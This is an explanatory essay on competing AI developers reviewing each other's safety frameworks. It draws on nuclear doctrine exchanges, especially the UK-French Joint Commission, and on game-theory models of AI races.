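# Joint review of competing AI developers' safety frameworks

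## What a joint review of safety frameworks is

In a joint review of safety frameworks, competing AI developers assess each other's policies on dangerous models, either directly or through a body they set up together. Each developer keeps control of its own models and makes its own decisions. The nearest precedents are in nuclear diplomacy, where governments that would never share command of their weapons have met to explain when they might use them.

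### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy naming dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards or halts that follow. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had written one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, which has since updated it.

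Most frameworks center on a conditional promise, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "if-then commitment". The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training. Good testers try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a determined user will do the same. The "then" covers two kinds of safeguards. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The other limits what customers can do with the released product. If the safeguards fall short, some developers promise to stop the release,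 or to stop development altogether.

Not every framework has all these parts. METR found safeguards on release in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in seven.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, has two levels, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)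 that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Developers rewrite these policies often. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's, four of them newer than the February 2026 version. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A comparison of two frameworks may therefore be out of date within months. The law does little to determine what the policies contain. Many of the measures remain voluntary, as the *International AI Safety Report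 2025* (2025) noted in its November update. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer defines its own thresholds.

### Nuclear doctrines

A nuclear doctrine is the principles a state sets out for when and how it would use its nuclear forces. Ingram's *Nuclear Doctrine* (2019) described it as the goals and missions that guide how a state deploys and uses those forces, and that determine which ones it builds and what it declares in public.

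Russia's current nuclear doctrine, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), is structured much like a safety framework. It lists five conditions that could lead to nuclear use, among them reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way and a conventional attack that critically threatens Russian sovereignty or territory. The President decides whether to use nuclear weapons and may inform other states of the decision. The government may adjust the whole text as circumstances change, and it has already changed the condition for answering a conventional attack. In the 2020 version, that condition was a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Other states set different conditions. Britain would consider use only in extreme circumstances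 of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first.

A doctrine and a framework each contain a trigger, a way of detecting it, a response, a decision-maker and a procedure for revision. But a state responds to its trigger by threatening force against someone else, while a developer responds by restraining itself. Vagueness also serves a different function. Ingram explained that military planners keep red lines blurred to preserve their freedom of action and to stop an enemy from operating just below the line. Russia lists uncertainty for the adversary among its principles, and the UK government professes "deliberate ambiguity" in *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. An AI developer deters nobody by hiding the point at which it would stop training. Its vagueness has other causes, including ignorance. In a policy passage reproduced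 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic concedes that for some worrying capabilities the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present".

Both kinds of document can also mislead readers about practice. Topychkanov, a scholar of nuclear policy, has warned that doctrine and actual military plans are not always the same. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticized the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves, which readers have to look for in the reports OpenAI publishes with each model.

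### What makes two frameworks compatible

Compatibility here has three senses, and two frameworks can pass on one and fail on another.

Frameworks are compatible, in the sense that they can be translated into each other, if a reviewer can take a level in one and find where it falls in the other. A shared label doesn't guarantee this, since Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called "High", but Microsoft's is one of four levels and OpenAI's is one of two. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "Critical Capability Levels", and the company added a further level, "Tracked", in April 2026. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States (the P5) had the same problem with nuclear terms and compiled a joint glossary. The P5's *Strategic risk reduction* (2021) lists the glossary among their measures against misunderstanding.

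The next sense concerns restraint, meaning that neither framework should give the other side a reason to loosen its own. Erästö and Topychkanov (2020) argued in *Towards Greater Nuclear Restraint* that the mere perception of a reckless rival leads states to build more weapons and raise alert levels. Their example is a suspected Russian doctrine of striking early with a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war. Russia denies having such a doctrine, but the United States developed new low-yield weapons to counter it. For AI developers, the danger comes from the competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards because of what rivals do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's framework has such a clause, which applies if a rival releases a high-risk model.

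The remaining sense is prediction, which means knowing in advance what the other side will do in an emergency. The P5 wanted communication channels for states to clarify their intentions, and procedures to give leaders more time to decide. Similarly, a developer whose rival has just had its model weights stolen would want to know whether the rival will halt, whom it will warn, and how soon.

If two companies adopt the same framework word for word, including the same competitor clause, each framework translates perfectly into the other's terms, but each company can still cite the other as an excuse for cutting safeguards. A company could also announce that it will release every model whatever the tests show. Its rivals could then predict its behaviour exactly, and they would all have a reason to cut their own safeguards.

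### Degrees of access

Joint reviews differ most in how much each side lets the other see. The most limited form is an exchange of documents, which is how the P5 present their nuclear doctrines to one another. Britain, which took the chair in September 2025, reported two meetings that included exchanges on doctrine, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). For AI developers, this step requires almost no new disclosure, since their frameworks are already public.

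Questioning goes further, because the other side has to explain what it meant. After a series of workshops, the European Leadership Network, a think tank, recommended that the P5 answer a set of specific questions about their doctrines and publish the collated replies. Being questioned does not oblige anyone to change anything. One contribution to the network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) describes the P5 process as a "consultative forum, not a negotiating body".

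In reciprocal testing, two developers each run their own safety tests on the other's released models. They can do this because released models are on sale. Nuclear diplomacy has no real counterpart, since a state cannot buy a rival's warhead to test it.

Inspecting premises or internal records gives reviewers the most access. In a military example, British officials observed Operation Poker, a French nuclear exercise, in December 2025. CSIS's *Northwood Declaration* described this as the first time they had done so. In AI, the most extensive form is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's.

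### Where operational integration begins

Joint review stops short of operational integration, which means shared control of systems, plans or decisions. France and Britain have been working close to that boundary on nuclear weapons. The UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025) describes the two countries' nuclear forces as "independent, but can be coordinated" and sets up a steering group to cover policy, capabilities and operations. Its companion declaration, *Lancaster House 2.0*, aims to improve the two governments' understanding of each other's policies, doctrine and plans, which is still review. It also aims to strengthen their ability to make coordinated decisions in a crisis, which leans towards integration. When James McMurdock, an independent British MP, asked the government about the impact of the Northwood statement, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that only the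 Prime Minister can authorise the firing of British nuclear weapons (UK Defence Journal, *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*).

Pollard's answer provides a workable test, which is whose consent an action requires. A developer that opens its test records to a rival gives up their secrecy but still makes its own decisions. If it cannot resume training until the rival agrees, the two have integrated that decision. Promises to warn a rival before a release, or to pause if the rival pauses, fall in between because the developer still decides but has somewhat limited its choices.

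### Who does the reviewing

Rival developers are well-informed reviewers because they build the same kind of system and know where a test can go wrong. But they also gain from a competitor's embarrassment, or from a tacit agreement that neither will look too hard, and what they learn from the review may be commercially useful.

When the rivals jointly own the reviewing body, they don't review each other directly, though they still fund it and appoint its leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring such a body, modeled on the American self-regulator for brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). An independent third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, answers to none of the companies, but its review counts as joint only if the rivals commission it together and share the results.

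Real arrangements mix these types. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, citing The Information, reports that the planned body would set the qualifications for independent auditors and that its founders are still debating whether it should also test models itself. Its auditors would be independent of each company but would need credentials from an organisation that the companies own.

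### An invented example

Take two imaginary developers, Alder and Rowan, with the following rules on cyberattacks.

| | Alder | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Severe": the model breaks into well-defended networks by itself | "Tier 3": the model at least halves the time a professional team needs to break into a company network |
| Test | 50 simulated networks; five break-ins cross the line | A team that needs 30 hours without the model repeats the job with it; 15 hours or less crosses the line |
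| Response | Training stops until security improves | Training continues; only vetted customers get the model |
| Competitor clause | Safeguards may drop if a rival releases a similar model without them | None |

Each company learns from an exchange of documents that Alder would stop training where Rowan would restrict sales, and that only Alder can set its commitment aside. Alder looks stricter, but neither company can tell from the documents whose threshold a given model would cross first, or whether Alder would treat a release to vetted customers as a release "without" safeguards.

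Questioning settles some of this, although the answers rest on each company's word. Alder explains that "well-defended" means fully patched and watched by security staff. Both sides now expect a model to become a useful assistant to professionals long before it can beat such defences alone, so Rowan will usually act earlier than Alder, but less drastically. Alder also confirms in writing that vetting customers counts as a safeguard, which removes one excuse for Alder to loosen its own safeguards.

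Then they test each other's products. Rowan's team, using a model that Alder sells to anyone, finishes in 11 hours. This model falls between the two companies' thresholds. Rowan would have restricted it, but Alder has broken no rule, since the model alone got into only one of the 50 networks. Alder then repeats Rowan's test on Rowan's model. Rowan had measured 18 hours and released the model freely, but Alder's staff connect it to better hacking tools and get 14. Rowan's threshold was sound, but its testing was weak, and reading and questioning would not have shown this. Neither company has learned anything about the other's unreleased models, and refusals built into the released models may hide some of what those models can do.

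Inspection reveals more. Rowan's staff learn from Alder's records that an unreleased model broke into four networks, one short of the threshold, and that an argument about whether to rerun the test with more attempts is unresolved. They also find that Alder took nine days in a drill to carry out a halt that Rowan had assumed would take an afternoon. They see much of Alder's next product in the process, but they still cannot know what Alder's chief executive would do if a competitor were a month ahead. If Rowan's inspectors could order the rerun themselves, the two companies would have moved into operational integration.

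### Kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence settles whether rivals can review each other's safety frameworks well. Formal models can show when a rival gains by disclosing or by loosening its safeguards, but only under assumptions that real companies may not meet. The record of doctrine talks and arms control commissions shows what adversaries were willing to discuss and how they handled disputes, but not what would have happened without the meetings. Studies of peer review and auditing in other industries come closer to measuring results, though the hazards in those industries are older and better understood. Comparisons of AI frameworks show what developers have promised, and reciprocal tests show how particular models behaved when tested, but how companies act under pressure remains largely unobserved. Studying competition and secrecy law can establish what developers may share, but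 not whether sharing it would help. The new review bodies have charters and plans to examine but very little performance.

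## What models of rivalry predict about joint review

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist gives each outcome a number for each side, the payoff, and works out what a side seeking the highest payoff would do. In the simplest model of AI rivalry, two developers have one choice each. A developer can restrain itself, which here means slowing or stopping when its safety framework requires it, or it can race. One illustrative set of payoffs, the same for both sides, looks like this:

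| Payoff to a developer that | if its rival restrains itself | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| races | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best when both hold back, since a disaster would hurt them both. A developer that holds back while its rival races loses its customers and is still exposed to the danger. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only when p is above 2/3. A developer that puts p at 60% expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back.

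The heads of two leading developers have described their preferences in roughly these terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

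### Why a promise may carry no information

A developer can't learn a rival's plans by asking, because a rival that plans to race will make the same promise of restraint as an honest one. The racing rival gets 3 if it persuades the developer to hold back and only 2 if it doesn't. A developer that understands this keeps its estimate at 60%. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. The remarks at Davos have this weakness too, since an executive who intended to race would have had a reason to make them.

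A promise becomes credible if the speaker has no reason to lie. Suppose a developer got 1 instead of 3 from racing against a restrained rival. If it planned to race, it would then prefer its rival to race as well, so a false promise of restraint would only hurt it. Developers' interests probably align in this way on some matters, such as warnings that thieves are exploiting a flaw in software they all use. They are less likely to align on who halts training.

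The risk of detection can also deter lying. Lying gains the racing developer one point (3 instead of 2), so the expected penalty must be larger than that. If only one lie in four is detected, the penalty must exceed 4 points, the payoff from mutual restraint.

Finally, a promise can come with an action that a dishonest speaker would be unwilling to take. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could use such signals to assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to "tie hands" by committing publicly, so that breaking the commitment later would damage the government's reputation. They identified two difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once the prize is within reach. The "type shift problem" is that intentions can change, because leaders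 change their minds or are replaced.

Both difficulties apply to companies. A published safety framework constrains a developer to some extent, but the developer can rewrite it, and a new chief executive may care less about a predecessor's promises. Patell and Guest also considered "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make breaking a promise very difficult or impossible. For an AI developer, the obvious guarantee would be to give an outsider a veto over training, which would be operational integration.

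### What a review adds

A joint review gives a developer evidence about a rival beyond the rival's own promise. Suppose that 60 of 100 rivals like the one above comply with their frameworks, and that a review passes all 60 but fails half of the other 40. Of the 80 rivals that pass, 60 comply, so seeing a rival pass raises the developer's confidence that it complies from 60% to 75%. Restraint now yields 3 and racing 2.75, so the developer holds back.

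If a lax review passes nine in ten non-compliant rivals, 96 of the 100 rivals pass, and the developer's confidence that a passing rival is compliant rises only to 62.5%. Restraint then yields 2.5 and racing 2.625, so the developer still races. The two options yield the same when the review passes three quarters of non-compliant rivals. If it passes more than that, the developer races no matter how many visits the reviewers make.

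If racing against a restrained rival is instead worth 5, racing is better whether the rival holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so a developer would race even if it were certain what its rival would do. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A review could still help by triggering penalties for racing. If a developer is 75% confident that its rival will hold back, the expected value of racing is 4.25 and that of restraint is 3, so an expected penalty above 1.25 would make restraint the better choice.

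Researchers disagree about which of these two games AI developers and their governments are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between competing economies as a prisoner's dilemma, because each cares about its capability relative to the other's and safety work slows its progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of states, makes the winner's advantage a variable from 0 to 1, where 1 means winner takes all. The game may also change over time. If the prize grows as models improve, a payoff of 3 can become 5, as in the power shift problem, and a review that worked last year would stop working.

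The example makes two further assumptions that may not hold for real companies. It equates compliance with restraint, but a developer whose framework is undemanding or has a competitor clause can comply with it and still race. It also treats the rival's conduct as fixed, although the rival is making the same calculation. If only one side's review results are available, the side that learns nothing stays at 60% and races, so both sides need to be reviewed and to see each other's results.

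Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. Their general appetite for risk mattered less. But these were exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and the participants were not running companies.

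### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

A review that shows a developer whether its rival follows the rules may also show how capable the rival is. The best-known model of an AI race suggests that this second kind of knowledge can be harmful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

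If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the runner-up has no incentive to overtake it. Let Δ be the leader's capability advantage, s its safety level and e the enmity between teams. The runner-up can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level at which the leader still wins, up to the maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

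Armstrong and colleagues derived the overall risk for three states of knowledge. Putting some values into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

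With two bitter rivals, each step towards openness makes a disaster more likely. Ignorance is safest in all three columns, but a joint review could hardly restore it, since companies already know a good deal about their own models. The relevant comparison is therefore between the second and third rows, where the effect of publishing capabilities depends on the setting. In the right-hand column, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill, publishing them reduces the risk from 78% to 67%.

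In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption for a race between two states. They added luck, with a number, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. In their model, states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are nearly level. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a lead is highly decisive.

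People still disagree about how decisive the race between AI developers is. Several companies sell comparable models, and a small lead in a product market rarely eliminates the competition. But Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one, which would make the race decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety. A loser with some influence fits AI developers better than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a company in second place also trains and releases models.

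All this information concerns capability. Neither model includes a review that reveals only whether a rival keeps its promises. A body that certified compliance without publishing how close each developer was to the next threshold would avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described, though rivals would still learn from a halt under a framework that a developer had crossed a threshold.

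### Rivals who can watch and respond

In the models above, each side chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch each other and adjust, which makes information more useful.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. Further progress at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, both may race forever.

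Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may either stop together or race forever. A firm is willing to stop first only when trust is high. This resembles the worked example, in which a review matters if it lifts confidence over a threshold, except that faster news of a rival's halt can prevent firms from stopping, while even faster news can make stopping possible again. In one illustration, the chance that the rival would ever stop is only about 8%, but the danger is so great that stopping can still be the better choice. When news takes three time units to arrive on average, the two firms can stop together. With a delay of one unit, neither ever stops, and with half a unit stopping becomes possible again. At the one-unit delay, a firm loses little by continuing until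 it confirms that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other. When news is very fast, a rational rival soon copies whoever stops first.

A firm in that model cannot restart, which is unrealistic for AI developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and resume, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen whenever the most advanced AI model is ahead of that research. Each firm can either race or "pace", which means keeping its model level with safety research. The paper also covers the case where a firm sees its rival's progress only at release. Suppose that safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race and that models stay internal for six months. A firm that secretly races during those months gets three months of full-speed work ahead of a pacing rival before the rival can react.

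Whether such a delay matters depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is low, firms race even with short delays, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive a delay of any length. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only delays up to a certain length, and a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its progress earlier. Fudenberg and Koh name an embedded evaluator, such as METR, as a way to do this. Their result assumes that both firms agree on how large the danger is, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

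Verifying what a rival is doing helps only while there is time to respond. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification can calm the early stages of a race, but a competitor that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is close to a decisive one. The paper proposes pairing verification with a way of sharing the prize, which would reduce the benefit of winning alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a related test to agreements between states, based on how much defecting first would improve a state's chance of winning. Agreements based on verification alone may do badly on this test because a state could defect suddenly.

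These results conflict less with Armstrong and colleagues' findings than they first appear to. A developer that expects many more rounds can respond to a rival's cheating, so it benefits from learning about it early. Near the end of a decisive race, there is no later round in which to respond, and news that a rival is close mainly gives a developer a reason to hurry.

### Transparency against security

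Reviewers may also learn things that the reviewed side needs to keep secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) identified this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to show that a state is complying, but not so thorough that it threatens the state's security. If every inspection that would show compliance would also give the inspecting side a large military advantage, no agreement is viable, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race. The advantage arises because information that shows compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar with Vaynman. Coe and Vaynman's basic model has one side that arms and another that monitors, but they showed in an appendix that the main results hold when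 both sides may arm.

The earlier payoffs can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the methods a developer learns during a review raise its payoff from racing against a restrained rival from 3 to 3 + x. The confidence it needs before it will hold back then rises from 2/3 to 2/(3 − x). The strict review, which produces 75% confidence, still works if x is below 1/3, and a perfect review would work if x were below 1. If an inspection caught every cheat but leaked methods worth 1.5, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival would be 4.5, and the inspection would be worse than one that caught half the cheats and leaked nothing.

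AI developers risk less from inspection than states do in one respect. Leaked secrets usually cost a company money but don't destroy it, whereas an inspector who finds a missile site has learned where an enemy could strike. However, training methods are easy to copy, and a developer can't take them back once an inspector has seen them. An outside reviewer that reported only a pass or a fail would leak less to rivals, though this would work only if rivals trusted its verdict without seeing the evidence.

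The balance of the trade-off can also change over time. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception may take a risk on intensive verification. A change of leadership at an AI company might have a similar effect, although nobody appears to have tested this.

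### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players, while a review body for AI would have several members and many developers outside it. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and one racing rival is enough to ruin the benefits of restraint. If each rival passes the strict review and their decisions are independent, the developer is 75% confident in each but only 42% confident in all three. To be more than 2/3 confident in all three, it needs about 87% confidence in each. If its confidence in each starts at 60%, the review can pass no more than about one in five non-compliant developers, compared with three in four when there is only one rival.

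Some results still hold with more players. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for stopping under perfect observation extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. The argument still requires every firm to be rational and visible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the opposite possibility, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs are probably far from the frontier, so a review body may not need them as members, but it would need any developer that could catch up while the others held back.

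### Reviewers with interests of their own

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, information about rivals arrives without anyone deciding how strict a review should be. Reviewers in a joint body would have to decide, and they might have reasons to be lenient. A developer that fails a rival this year may be inspected by that rival next year, and a public failure could lead regulators to act against the whole industry. Peer review in other industries provides some evidence of how reviewers behave under such pressures.

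A pass is weaker evidence of compliance if the developer reading it suspects that the reviewer is lenient. Suppose that a strict reviewer fails half of non-compliant developers, a lenient one passes everyone, and the developer cannot tell which kind issued the verdict. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is lenient, it expects three quarters of non-compliant rivals to pass, which is the break-even point. If it thinks leniency is any more likely than that, it will race whatever the verdict.

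Rivals may also review each other too harshly. If the strict review wrongly failed one compliant developer in five, a pass would still raise confidence that a rival complies to about 71%, enough to justify restraint. But 12 of the 60 compliant rivals would fail, and a developer that believed the verdicts would race against all 12.

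## How governments have compared nuclear doctrines

Officials comparing nuclear doctrines have explained their own and asked about the other side's, but they have never graded each other pass or fail, the way reviewers do in the models. They usually kept the answers secret, so outsiders have to infer the effects from what the governments did afterwards. Britain and France, allies with separate nuclear forces, have compared doctrines this way for more than thirty years. Adversaries have tried it too, but have achieved less.

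### Britain and France before 1992

*Entente Nucleaire* (Tertrais, 2012) describes at least one failed attempt at nuclear cooperation between Britain and France in every decade from the 1960s onwards. Tertrais worked on strategic affairs in the French defence ministry from 1993 to 2001, so he saw much of the later history from the inside. In detailed talks in 1972 and 1973, the British and French general staffs mainly discovered how strongly they disagreed about flexible response, the NATO strategy of answering an attack in graded steps that could include limited nuclear strikes. By 1985, according to the former foreign secretary David Owen, the two countries had "no relationship, either formal or informal" on nuclear weapons or strategy.

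The United States often obstructed exchanges between Britain and France. Britain relies on American missiles, and its agreements with Washington limit what it may pass on. In the early 1970s, when the French navy was building its first missile submarines, it asked London how the British managed living conditions on board. Washington blocked the reply. This became known as the cornflakes saga, because the rules seemed to forbid even discussing what submariners ate. An AI developer with obligations to a cloud provider or a government could face the same difficulty, because it may not have the right to share some of what a reviewer wants to see.

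Relations between Britain and France warmed in the late 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher worried that the United States might give up nuclear weapons. The two governments came close to building a common air-launched missile, whose warhead would have been a "black box" that the joint industrial team never opened. In 1989 they reportedly recognised that their doctrines differed less than they had thought. Yet Michael Quinlan, the senior official at the British defence ministry until 1992, recalled that there was still "very little Franco-British exchange about our nuclear forces" when he left.

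### The Joint Commission

Britain and France set up the Joint Commission on Nuclear Policy and Doctrine in autumn 1992, on the initiative of their defence ministers, Malcolm Rifkind and Pierre Joxe. France hoped the commission would help give the new European Union a nuclear dimension, while Britain hoped it would draw France closer to NATO. According to Tertrais, each country understood the other's aim and thought the two were compatible.

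The commission probably did not arise from President Clinton's cancellation of a British nuclear test in Nevada, although *The Northwood Declaration*, a 2025 commentary from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, traces it to that decision. The two governments had already created the commission when Clinton took office in January 1993. An American moratorium on testing did shake British confidence in Washington in 1992, before he was president.

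Each country sent one senior official from its foreign ministry and one from its defence ministry to the commission, each with one member of staff, for a total of eight people. Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, contains the fullest official description of their work. Jeremy Hanley, a defence minister, told MPs in November 1993 that the officials reported to ministers as necessary. They had compared the two countries' approaches to the role of deterrence, nuclear doctrines and concepts, missile defence, arms control and non-proliferation. He said the aim was to deepen the dialogue "rather than to arrive at agreed Franco-British public positions". The United States would not take part, because Britain held similar discussions with it separately and within NATO.

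The MP who had asked the question also wanted the commission's documents. Hanley answered that it had so far produced no papers suitable for the parliamentary library. According to Tertrais, however, it had given ministers a substantial report in July 1993. The report covered doctrine, nuclear testing, disarmament, and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. At the same summit the two governments made the commission permanent.

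Later answers were shorter and more confident. In January 1995 another defence minister, Nicholas Soames, said the commission's work had shown an "identity of approach" on fundamental policy issues, and that the details were "of course, confidential between the two Governments" (Hansard, 1995). In October he put the number of meetings at two or three a year (Hansard, 1995). Tertrais gives two a year at first and later one, excluding staff meetings. Parliament therefore knew who attended, roughly how often they met and which subjects they discussed, but could not check whether the two approaches were identical.

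Some of the most useful work may have been the least formal. Officials used fictitious scenarios to discuss how each country would manage a crisis and what principles guided its nuclear planning. A foreign official can learn little from a written doctrine about what the other government would do on the third day of a confrontation, but in a scenario somebody has to give an answer. Such exchanges would help a government predict its partner's response, which is one sense of compatibility. The governments have not published the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell how often the answers surprised the other side.

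### From Chequers to Northwood

In October 1995 French President Jacques Chirac and British Prime Minister John Major met at Chequers. They declared that they could not see a threat to one country's vital interests that would not also threaten the other's. They promised to deepen cooperation while "retaining the independence of our nuclear forces", and told the commission to continue the work.

This was the kind of agreed public position that Hanley had said two years earlier was not the commission's focus. It was also cautious, since the two leaders created no duty to consult and did not say what either would do if the other came under threat. Politically, it helped that Britain had refrained from joining the international outcry over France's last series of nuclear tests, which was then under way.

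Contacts between the two countries' armed forces grew alongside the commission. They began holding talks twice a year on submarine operations, the management of their forces and nuclear security, and found the response to nuclear accidents an especially fruitful subject. From 2000, missile submarines made occasional visits to each other's bases. French scientists and officials visited Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment a handful of times a year in the 1990s and more than 40 times a year by the late 2000s. British visits to the French equivalent rose from about a dozen a year to more than 70.

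A British and a French missile submarine collided in 2009, despite years of discussion between the two countries about submarine operations. Those discussions had evidently not covered enough to keep the boats apart. Patrol areas are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets, whereas doctrine had been easier to discuss because neither side had to reveal the location of its forces. After the collision, according to the IISS, the two countries adopted technical measures to make another less likely.

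In 2010 the two governments next signed the Lancaster House treaties, one of which set up the Teutates project, and agreed to build Epure, a shared X-ray facility in France where each country can check the safety and reliability of its warheads without exploding one. They did it largely to save money. But Cormarie (2024), in *Can the United Kingdom and France Team Up*, noted that Epure has areas reserved for France to experiment on its own warheads, because France does not share those results.

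Cormarie also observed that nuclear cooperation stayed healthy through Brexit and years of tense political rhetoric, while joint work on conventional weapons suffered disappointments, including the failure to build a combat aircraft. He attributed this partly to the binding terms of the 2010 treaty. The commission had no such terms, but it has still met regularly since 1992, according to the Atlantic Council. Meetings between officials that require few resources may survive simply because nobody gains much by cancelling them.

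The two governments went further in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, announcing that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. The IISS pointed out that Britain had publicly considered this only with the United States, and France had never publicly considered it with anyone. The new Nuclear Steering Group also has more authority than the commission had, since the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office lead it. *France and the United Kingdom* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives submarine deployment as an example of what the group may cover.

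The Steering Group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. Its members discussed how to coordinate the two deterrents and watched the French exercise Operation Poker, according to the Cabinet Office's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025).

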